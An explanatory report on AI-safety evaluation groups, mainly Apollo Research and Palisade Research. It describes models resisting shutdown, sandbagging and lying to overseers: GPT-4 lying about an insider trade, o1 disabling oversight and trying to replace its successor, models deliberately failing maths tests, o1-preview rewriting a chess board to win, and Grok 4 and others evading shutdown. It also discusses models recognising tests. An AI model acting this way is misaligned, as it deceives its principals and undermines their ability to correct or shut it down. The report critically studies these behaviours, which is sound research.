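Poll results also depend on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems, and they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When asked to choose between that ban and mandatory safety measures, they chose the safety measures by 66% to 21%. A press release that reported only the 63% preference for a ban would be accurate but would mislead readers about what most voters want. To its credit, the institute asked both questions, so readers can compare the results.

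A large majority also has little political force if voters don't care much about the issue. The institute conceded at its launch that AI was less salient than other topics because AI had so far had only moderate effects. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reported that under 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. In the *AIPI Survey*, by contrast, 74% called AI regulation extremely or somewhat important. People readily call a subject important when a pollster brings it up, but a politician needs to know whether they will still have it in mind when they vote.

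The institute's own results from California suggest that many of them wouldn't be. In July 2024 it asked whether a state representative's support for an AI safety bill would affect respondents' votes. 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for the representative, and 16% said more likely to vote against. These figures probably overstate the effect, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill.

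### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

That bill was Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model to make safety plans meant to prevent mass damage or casualties. Both sides used polls while the bill was before the legislature and the governor, and their results were far apart:

| Poll in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% |
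| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, August | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 62% | 25% |

In its July poll question, the institute described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by the opponents' argument that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Although the question covered both sides, the description that preceded their arguments made the bill sound reasonable.

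Bold Decision, a polling firm, tested the bill very differently. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that respondents first read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question contained no argument for the bill. The poll's margin of error, ±3.09 points, is exactly what simple random sampling would give for 1,005 people, so it doesn't account for weighting.

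The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the result shortly before the Assembly voted. The American Prospect obtained the full question, which the Chamber hadn't initially published, and pointed out that the bill applied only to models more expensive than any known at the time. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the question a "push poll", one designed to move opinion rather than measure it, and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. A Democratic strategist with no role in the bill told the magazine that the institute's question was much fairer, but acknowledged that people could disagree about which arguments it should have included.

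Wiener's criticism was largely justified, because a question about fines for small startups can't measure support for a bill aimed at developers with $100 million to spend on one model.

However, the institute was hardly disinterested. Its July poll reached the public partly through *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), a release from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. In August Anthropic was asking for changes to the bill, and the AI Policy Institute responded with *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. Other supporters had their own polls. In a sponsor's national survey, released with Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), 80% of registered voters wanted the governor to sign.

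The best evidence comes from a poll that the institute drafted with a skeptic of AI regulation. After criticism of the earlier polls, Colson worked out new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes the result. The main question mentioned safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It first gave the opponents' case that the bill could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI, which critics considered essential even for safety research. This was a stronger case than the one in July.

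Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The difference from July's 59% support is within the margins of error. The institute's wording had therefore not created the majority, at least when respondents read a fair description of the bill.

Support weakened as the survey went on. When respondents read fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they saw which public figures and groups were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The institute used the first result for its headline, but the last is probably the best guide to how a real campaign would have gone, because voters would have heard from both sides repeatedly and learned who backed each one.

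These polls also suggest that most Californians had no settled view of the bill. Changing the introductory paragraph moved support from 28% to 62%. In the July survey, 38% weren't sure how their representatives should vote. A later question in the same survey, on whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, had no "not sure" option. Nearly everyone answered it, and 60% said "just right". Rethink Priorities had warned in 2023 about such pseudo-opinions, which people form only because they are asked.

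Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes. The institute had expected majorities in its polls to give politicians an incentive to act. Many legislators did vote for the bill, though nobody has shown that the polls were the reason. The majorities didn't prevent the governor's veto.

### Who used the polls, and the turn to swing districts

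Journalists have been the most visible users of the institute's polls. Axios covered the launch poll, as did The Hill in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, and Politico's California newsletter mentioned the institute's results alongside the Chamber's in 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, commented on the first poll, according to DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023). Advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute, used the numbers in their own campaigns.

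There is much less evidence that officials used the polls. The institute promised lawmakers polling on their own proposals, and some may well have relied on it in private, but there is no well-documented case of a lawmaker changing position because of it. At most, the record shows that the institute gave reporters and campaigners figures to cite when someone said that voters didn't want regulation.

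In 2026 the institute began polling voters in places where legislators might have more reason to listen. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026) gives district-level results for a January poll of 2,830 likely voters in ten congressional districts, from Arizona's 6th to Wisconsin's 3rd. The February poll covered eight states that were all due to elect a senator that November. Polling these voters fits the original plan to pressure lawmakers better than a national survey does, since a representative in a close race cares most about the people who can vote her out. But each district had only 248 to 300 respondents, so the margin of error for any one district is about ±6 points even before weighting.

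The June 2026 poll covered proposals then under discussion in Washington. White House officials were considering a formal safety review of the most advanced models before release, and 65% of likely voters supported it, with 19% opposed. When asked to choose between a mandatory and a voluntary review, 65% preferred the mandatory one and 22% the voluntary one. A bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies had 69% support and 14% opposition. All three questions described both options or gave both sides' arguments, and Democrats and Republicans answered them similarly.

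The institute has also changed how it describes itself. Its home page, *Understanding AI's Trajectory to Inform the National Conversation*, now presents its work as "independent research and polling" and no longer mentions shaping opinion or pressuring lawmakers. The page still features, without a date, the 2023 result that 62% of Americans are concerned about AI and 21% are excited. In the institute's June 2026 poll, those figures were 56% and 18%. The difference may only reflect a change in how the institute found its respondents, but the two polls don't show that concern has grown since the launch.

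## Apollo Research: testing models for deception

Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's seven founders, worked on AI forecasting there before he turned to testing models. In May 2023 he and seven colleagues launched Apollo Research in London to look for one danger, a model that appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones.

Apollo Research's founders thought this kind of deception was a crucial step in many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. They also expected detecting it to help with other safety work. If developers can't tell an honest model from one that is pretending, they can't tell whether a new training method has worked. The founders called their approach "narrow and deep", in contrast to the "broad and less deep" approach of ARC Evals. They thought a second team would be worthwhile even if it did the same work as ARC Evals, because two teams are less likely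 to miss the same thing.

### Behavior and internal workings

Apollo's original plan had two parts, one of which was behavioral testing, or giving a model tasks and recording what it does. Apollo meant to test separately for the ingredients of deception, such as whether a model has goals, whether it can work out which steps serve a goal, and whether it has situational awareness, meaning it knows it is a model that people train and test. The founders compared this to finding that somebody has enough uranium for an atomic bomb but can't build one. Testing the ingredients separately was also safer than creating a fully deceptive model to study.

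The other part was interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The founders expected that sufficiently capable models could fool every behavioral test, so evaluators would eventually have to look inside them. Because the methods available in 2023 weren't good enough to use on the leading models, Apollo researched interpretability separately and hoped to combine it with the behavioral tests later.

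Testing models for the abilities that underlie deception worked less well than the founders had hoped. A research note in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its publications and model tests, reports that such tests were limited predictors of how models would do in tests of deceptive behavior itself. This weakens some of Apollo's early conclusions, such as its August 2024 judgment that OpenAI's GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic deception. Apollo based that judgment partly on tests of the model's self-awareness and its ability to reason about what others believe.

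### The insider-trading demonstration

Apollo's first well-known result came from a direct test for deception. For the Bletchley summit in November 2023, it built a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio for an invented firm. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) described the simulation in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

The researchers put the model under pressure. A message from its manager said that the firm was doing badly and needed much better results. The model looked for promising trades and found none, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Then another trader passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. If it traded on the tip anyway, the manager asked it to explain the trade, and later asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

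GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three quarters of the runs. When it did, it hid the real reason from its manager about 90% of the time, so about two thirds of all runs included both the trade and the lie. It usually kept lying when the manager asked directly.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. The behavior became less common when there was less pressure, and much less common when the instructions explicitly ruled out insider trading, though it didn't disappear. They also tested whether the setup was causing the lies. GPT-4 had a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning, and Apollo Research later told the US standards agency NIST that this might have led the model to play a deceptive character. When they reran the simulation without the scratchpad, the model still sometimes traded on the tip and lied about it. They also reran a variation of the experiment in response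 to feedback from other researchers before finishing the paper.

The result shows that a model trained to be honest can lie to the person it works for without being told to. It doesn't show how often GPT-4 would do so in real use. Apollo classed this kind of work as red teaming, which it defined as searching for a capability without claiming how likely it is to appear in typical use. Apollo was founded to look for deceptively aligned models, which would have aims of their own and hide them over a long period. The experiment isn't evidence of that danger, because the goal of making money came from the researchers' instructions and the model lied about one trade in one conversation.

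Decision-makers at the summit saw the demonstration, and it also reached a much wider audience. Apollo Research (2024), a report on the organization's first year, lists coverage by the BBC and Bloomberg. Yoshua Bengio referred to the demonstration in a statement for a US Senate forum. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices insider trading, referred to it in a speech on AI and the law.

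### Scheming in six models

Apollo's next large study, published in December 2024, tested six leading models for what researchers call scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users don't share. Each test set the model's goal against what its developers wanted and let it act on that goal secretly. In most tests, the researchers supplied the goal and pressed the model to pursue it.

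*When AIs Scheme*, by edmon02, reports that five of the six models schemed in at least one test. The rates for particular actions were often low. Mezha.Media's *Нова модель ШІ o1 від OpenAI намагалася завадити себе вимкнути під час* (2024), a Ukrainian news report, says that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of the runs in which it had reason to expect a shutdown, and in under 1% when the researchers didn't press it to pursue its goal. In a test where it learned that a newer model would replace it, it tried to put itself in the new model's place 2% of the time. But it kept up its deception in response to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

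Apollo considered o1 too weak to cause a catastrophe this way, but the study changed what developers could claim about their models. In earlier work on safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe, Apollo had proposed that a developer could argue that its model can't reason its way to scheming, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that the developer's controls would contain it even if it tried. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) concluded that the first argument no longer held in general. Apollo recommended that developers monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models for signs of scheming, and it planned to work on tests for the other two arguments.

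### Training a model not to scheme

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of one way to train models not to scheme. OpenAI's researchers wrote rules against covert behavior and trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about those rules before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes tests in more than 180 environments, most of them unlike the ones used in training. The researchers counted "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test.

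| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is about a thirtyfold reduction for both models. The training was less successful at removing an existing goal. When the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage before the anti-scheming training, the training suppressed the goal, but the right prompts could bring it back. Covert actions also increased again when a model was trained further purely for performance after the anti-scheming training. This matters because developers keep training their models to perform better.

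Hobbhahn compared the problem to training hedge fund traders. A firm can run compliance workshops, but if it promotes people for their profits, traders may learn to hide violations instead of avoiding them.

### Do the tests measure anything real?

Critics can object that the scenarios behind these results are contrived, so the measured rates may be too high. They can also object that models may recognize a test and behave better than usual, in which case the rates are too low.

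Apollo's main answer to the first objection is that it claims only that models are capable of scheming, and its own summary of the 2024 study says they did so "when strongly nudged". It also has one example in which nobody supplied a goal, which Hobbhahn described to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Models learned during a test that doing too well at mathematics would lead developers to remove their mathematical ability, and some then deliberately got questions wrong, though nobody had asked them to preserve that ability. This is better evidence that a model can have preferences of its own, although researchers had still designed the situation to create a conflict.

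The second objection is more serious because it threatens reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model always passes the test. Write q for the probability that a deceptive model passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

If q is 0.2, a pass lowers the chance from 10% to about 2%. If q is 0.9 because deceptive models usually recognize the test, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

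Apollo itself has published much of the evidence for this problem. In the 2025 study, covert actions went up when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and went down when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement from training might therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

Hobbhahn thought this explained only a minority of the improvement. The share of cases in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from about 2% to about 4%, while covert actions fell by more than 12 percentage points. If the two rates come from comparable tests, the increase in recognition is too small to explain most of the fall. But the recognition rate counts only cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion. Hobbhahn also said that much of the models' reasoning was long and full of odd vocabulary that people couldn't interpret.

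As a more lasting solution, he proposed using many unrelated detection methods and keeping some entirely out of training, so that a model would have to fool methods it had never been trained against. He acknowledged that researchers were very far from having such a set.

The problem has since become worse. Apollo reported strong awareness of tests in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and in May 2026 it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had yet seen. At its launch, Apollo promised to use its position to make it widely known if its tools proved inadequate. Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned models were degrading, according to Apollo Research's *Our blog*. Such an admission is unusual from the head of a testing company, and it makes Apollo's more worrying findings easier to believe.

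### How a narrow subject found customers

Apollo found customers quickly. The British taskforce chose it as a partner in 2023, and the UK AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor, hired it to develop tests for deception. In its first year Apollo also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's service for fine-tuning models before its release, and advised another AI company on the part of its responsible scaling policy about deceptive models. By May 2024 Apollo had two commercial contracts and seven sources of philanthropic funding, and had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months.

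Its most visible work is testing models before release. Between August 2024 and July 2026 Apollo published findings from 16 such assessments, 12 of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. They vary a good deal in what they found:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied.
- GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than the human baseline.
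- Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).
- GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) showed no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

Apollo's narrow focus probably helped it win this work. A developer that already tests its models for help with weapons or hacking can add Apollo's section on deception to its safety documents without building its own team. In April 2025 OpenAI, one of Apollo's customers, also added two research categories related to scheming to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

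Most of these assessments compare a new model with earlier ones, which makes them useful for noticing a sudden change. But a finding of no substantially higher risk depends on the earlier models having been safe and on the tests working equally well for both.

### A company with a product

At its launch, Apollo expected to leave Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, within 6 to 12 months. Its founders hadn't decided whether it would become a nonprofit or a limited kind of for-profit company. They wrote that they would ideally rely on philanthropic and public money, and warned that maximizing profit from audits would create "obvious perverse incentives".

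The separation took more than two and a half years. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would find it hard to meet the growing demand for its work. Its leaders had also complained in both 2024 updates about the time they spent raising money. The venture firm 50Y led the first round of investment. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first such director is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's advisers. It is unclear how far such arrangements protect an evaluator that also earns money from AI companies.

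Apollo announced its main product, Watcher, the following month. It monitors coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, and can block an action that might leak data or delete files. In *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo Research offers a free version and a paid one for companies, and claims that Watcher catches 93% of severe failures while wrongly flagging under 1% of harmless actions. A company whose agents take 10,000 harmless actions a day could still get nearly 100 false alarms.

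Apollo no longer presents developing new interpretability methods as one of its main lines of work, though it still argues that evaluators need access to models' internals. Its first major interpretability project produced mostly negative results, and Apollo admitted that it had tried to scale the method up to large models too soon. By late 2024 it was working on a new way of breaking a model down into simpler parts, and on probes that look for deception in a model's internal activity. It found the probes useful as one safeguard among several but too unreliable on their own. Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who led this work, has since moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, and MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* lists him as a principal investigator there. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the organization's teams, which cover scheming research, monitoring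 and governance.

In the same update, Apollo also moved evaluations down to second priority, behind research into how scheming might arise in future models, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. One of its central questions is whether training on longer tasks makes models more likely to deceive people or gather resources. In July 2026 it published evidence that the reinforcement learning used to train commercial models makes them more inclined to seek whatever they believe a grader will reward. If so, a fall in visible misbehavior may only mean that models have learned what graders reward.

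This concern has changed how Apollo wants to test models. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. On 16 November, Apollo announced a trial of embedded evaluation. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

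Apollo will have access to selected training data and intermediate versions of models, far more than it needed for its 2023 trading simulation. Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote that study, was part of Apollo's founding team and later worked at OpenAI, is unimpressed. He said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after OpenAI's chief executive had already promised them employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes him and agrees that the terms fall well short of that promise, but welcomes the trial as a first step.

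## Palisade Research: demonstrations of AI risk for policymakers

Apollo's trading simulation became widely known outside AI research partly because anyone can picture a trader lying to a manager. Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has mainly produced results that are this easy to picture since Jeffrey Ladish founded it in 2023. Ladish had helped build Anthropic's information security program through his consulting company, Gordian, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website. Palisade's head of research, Volkov, summarized its work in the talk *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (2025): "We build demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public."

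Two early papers showed that people could cheaply remove the safety training from Meta's openly released Llama 2 models. Ladish discussed the papers in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024).

In one of Palisade's simplest demonstrations, used in test briefings, staff gave the audience a short cipher and a minute or two to think about how to solve it. They then gave the same cipher to DeepSeek R1, a model whose written reasoning is visible, and the audience watched it try one hypothesis after another. A staff member wrote in an online discussion that people often arrived insisting that models can't be creative, and stopped raising that objection afterward. An earlier version, which used a graduate-level mathematics problem, made much less of an impression because the audience couldn't follow the problem or the model's reasoning.

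### What a demonstration can prove

A demonstration shows that something can happen. An evaluation estimates how often it happens, or how well a model does it. If a model behaves in some way with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A behavior that occurs in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs. One transcript that shows the behavior is enough for a demonstration, and it is good evidence against the claim that models never do such things. An evaluator would have to count all 300 runs and show that the task resembles something people use the model for.

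Palisade's Misalignment Bounty of October 2025 was purely a demonstration project. Palisade asked the public for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and it reports on its website that it gave awards to nine of 295 submissions. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehavior, and Palisade didn't try to calculate one.

Palisade also runs evaluations, mostly of hacking ability. In November 2025 it reported that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Its two best-known studies are harder to classify because they report how often models show a behavior, as an evaluation does, but in scenarios that researchers built to bring out that behavior.

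### The chess study

The first, published in February 2025, reported what models did when told to win at chess against an opponent they could not beat. The opponent was Stockfish, a program stronger than any human player. TIME, which saw the results before publication, described tests of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by tampering with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five did not try unless the researchers gave them hints.

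Press reports disagree on the number of runs. TIME reported hundreds with each model, whereas another outlet counted 45 attempts in 122 games for o1-preview and 11 in 74 games for R1. The o1-preview counts match the reported rate of 37%, but the R1 counts give 15%, which differs from the reported rate. With 74 games, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

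Palisade's Ladish called the figures approximate because developers change their models without telling users. o1-preview had hacked more often in preliminary tests, but Palisade left those runs out of the final study after the rate dropped. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not hack. Volkov thought OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards, but outsiders could not tell whether it had fixed a general tendency or only this kind of case.

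Some of the coverage treated the models as if they had feelings. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), a Fortune article, carried a caption saying that AI "apparently doesn't like to lose at chess." The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to this way of talking, as López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. Bergstrom called it wild anthropomorphism to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it, which here included rewriting the board. A simpler explanation is that nobody had told the models to stick to legal moves. If they had been told and had still rewritten the board, López added, that would have been an alignment problem.

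Bergstrom is right about the word "cheating", but his explanation is incomplete, because the older models had the same opportunity and kept playing chess. In one run, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", so it had distinguished winning from winning fairly, which the instructions did not. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the wording of a task in a way its author didn't want. It is a problem because people can't write down every rule they take for granted.

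Palisade's researchers suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve hard problems. A later and broader study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), supports them. It found the behavior in models from all the frontier companies, and reinforcement learning substantially increased it. More reasoning effort also led to more exploits, and standard countermeasures applied when the models were used did not fully eliminate them. The chess study could not provide this evaluation, but without access to the companies' training data, the later study could not determine how much of the behavior came from exploits that training had rewarded.

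### The shutdown study

Palisade's second study, first published in July 2025, tested whether a model would let someone switch it off in the middle of a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), a philosophical paper on whether people could shut down dangerous AI systems, describes the expanded version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

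The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. More surprisingly, when the user told them to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its resistance to 67%, and giving the instruction priority over everything else lowered it to 2%.

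Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a different figure for Grok 4. After critics complained that the original instructions were ambiguous, Palisade ran follow-up tests with stricter wording. Resistance mostly fell, according to the article, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. The most likely reason the figures differ is that Palisade also varied where the instruction appeared, placing it either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. If so, nearly the same sentence could produce a resistance rate of 2% or 97% depending on its position. Neither number is a good measure of Grok 4's character, but both show that a clear order to permit shutdown can fail.

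### A survival drive or a confusing test?

The most thorough criticism came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, the team rebuilt the scenario and ran it 1,000 times under each of several conditions with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade and counted the model as compliant only if it went straight to the step that would shut it down. Even stopping to save its work counted as a failure.

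| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. The team concluded that the models had resisted because it was unclear which of two orders took priority. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, but none of the models did.

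Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often interpreted the whole scenario as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it had been warned in advance and still failed to comply, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini to someone in an escape room who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game. A reader of the post had instead asked whether a person told to take a math quiz and to let a visitor take their pen would hide the pen.

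The results don't rule out resistance. When n runs contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 0.6% for 500. The team also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most in Palisade's study. In the team's tests, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own, so small changes in wording clearly matter. Google DeepMind considered this a real concern, but classed it as a risk of accidents rather than evidence that models have their own agenda.

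The remaining disagreement is about what Palisade was looking for. Many different goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve them afterward. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is an old argument for expecting advanced AI to resist control. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its mathematics is following this logic, and that developers can't write an instruction against every such case. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown for the sake of an assigned task is much easier to fix than a general drive that persists across tasks. He was less worried about a model that obeys when developers tell it that human control always comes first.

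The evidence from this experiment better supports the researcher's view. Palisade itself preferred the explanation that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions, which doesn't require a survival drive. The staff member who described the cipher briefing recalled that the study grew out of an internal memo asking for demonstrations of instrumental convergence. He wrote that the study "doesn't really do that", but that Palisade published it because the result was interesting and surprising.

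Thorstad goes further, arguing that the study lends little support to fears of an existential catastrophe. It used a single task that involved no significant harm, and one of the 13 models caused most of the trouble that remained after clearer instructions. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the percentages, but they are weaker objections to the narrower claim that developers can't assume an off switch will work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), defended contrived tests on similar grounds. He said AI companies don't want their models to behave this way even in artificial scenarios, so the results show where safety techniques still fall short.

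### Recording the runs

Results this striking can make readers suspect that researchers picked the best transcripts or invented them. Volkov said that AI researchers often publish only selected runs, and that many papers come without code or data. Palisade adopted stricter practices from the social sciences. An independent provider records every exchange with a model, so Palisade can't alter the record later. The researchers store all data from an experiment alongside the code and generate their charts automatically from that data. Anyone with access can trace a figure on a chart, such as 13%, back to the individual judgments and transcripts behind it.

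According to Volkov, a critic who had attacked one of Palisade's studies in a viral Twitter thread withdrew the criticism after seeing the data. The DeepMind team used transcripts Palisade had released to build its own version of the shutdown test before Palisade shared the code. This is better evidence that openness helps, because the team didn't end up agreeing with Palisade.

Records of this kind protect against reporting only selected runs, but they can't show how an organization chose the experiment. Palisade's staff member said the team presents the argument for catastrophic risk to people one step at a time and notes where they become skeptical or lose interest. It then looks for behavior in a current model that illustrates that step and that non-experts will find understandable and "emotionally impactful". He denied that Palisade simply looks for frightening results, and said it would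 publish findings that hurt its political case. In February 2025 it published a partly reassuring study with RAND, which suggested that training models on biology texts was unlikely to make them better laboratory assistants.

Even so, a search meant to persuade skeptics will turn up more evidence for AI risk than against it. A legislator who sees five Palisade demonstrations learns that five things are possible, but very little about how many attempts produced nothing worth showing.

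### Briefings, hearings and press coverage

Palisade Research presents its results directly to policymakers in Washington. In a fundraising statement from late 2025, it said it had briefed executive branch officials and members of both houses of Congress. It also showed them METR's trend lines and the written reasoning of models from Apollo's work on scheming. Palisade therefore partly serves to distribute the work of other testing organizations, whose papers few legislators would read.

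Palisade's other route to policymakers has been the press. The Wall Street Journal, Fox News, BBC Newshour and MIT Technology Review covered its chess or shutdown results. Palisade used the press to advocate action as well as to supply information. In an interview about the chess study, Ladish said he hoped for "a lot more pressure from the government" and described the problem as a national security threat.

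Formal consultations seem to have mattered less. Palisade Research lists one response, from October 2024, to the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal that developers of advanced models and large computing clusters report to the government. Palisade wanted stronger requirements for models with both civilian and military uses.

Palisade says members of Congress have cited its research repeatedly, including in hearings. That is evidence of attention, and more than the AI Policy Institute can document for its polls. But Palisade doesn't name a bill or a vote that changed because of a demonstration. A Palisade staff member said, more modestly, that a demonstration might give an already worried official something concrete to show a boss before asking for action.

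### From "scary demos" to control

In the same online discussion, a critic went through Palisade's publications from before 2025 and found little about AI agents escaping human control. The publications included a tool that found recordings of a person's voice and cloned it, and a browser extension that rewrote web pages to manipulate the reader. The staff member, who had joined in November 2024, broadly agreed. His impression was that Palisade had started with "scary demos" and "cyber evals" and had since narrowed its focus. It was moving away from misinformation and AI assistance to terrorists because neither was central to how it expected AI agents to take control from people. Hacking, self-replication and the effect of training on a model's motives were still central.

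Palisade Research's description of itself reflects the change. Its team page names two subjects, the use of AI for cyberattacks and the "controllability" of frontier models. Its stated mission is to help people and institutions avoid permanent disempowerment by AI agents. For 2026 it planned a more systematic study of what drives models to act as they do, the question the shutdown study left open.

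Palisade still uses the older approach. In February 2026 it published a demonstration of shutdown resistance on a physical robot. In simulated trials, instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. A robot makes the result easier to film but adds little to the argument about why models resist. The staff member had said in 2025 that a robotics project, probably this one, would most likely not demonstrate any core step in Palisade's case.

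A week after the robot report, Palisade launched a YouTube channel. Its head of science communication, Petr Lebedev, had written and directed videos for the popular science channel Veritasium. In December 2025, Palisade had about seven months of funding left and was seeking donations to hire researchers and communicators. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that by autumn 2026 Palisade was also releasing interviews with current and former AI company employees about existential risk. The same post describes members of Congress rushing to meetings on the subject and attributes their new interest mainly to the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

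## Governments as customers: the UK taskforce, the White House commitments and later audit rules

Palisade takes its demonstrations to officials. In the summer of 2023 the British government had to produce its own demonstrations, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Britain would host the first AI Safety Summit. The government had £100 million for its AI taskforce but almost nobody who could test a model.

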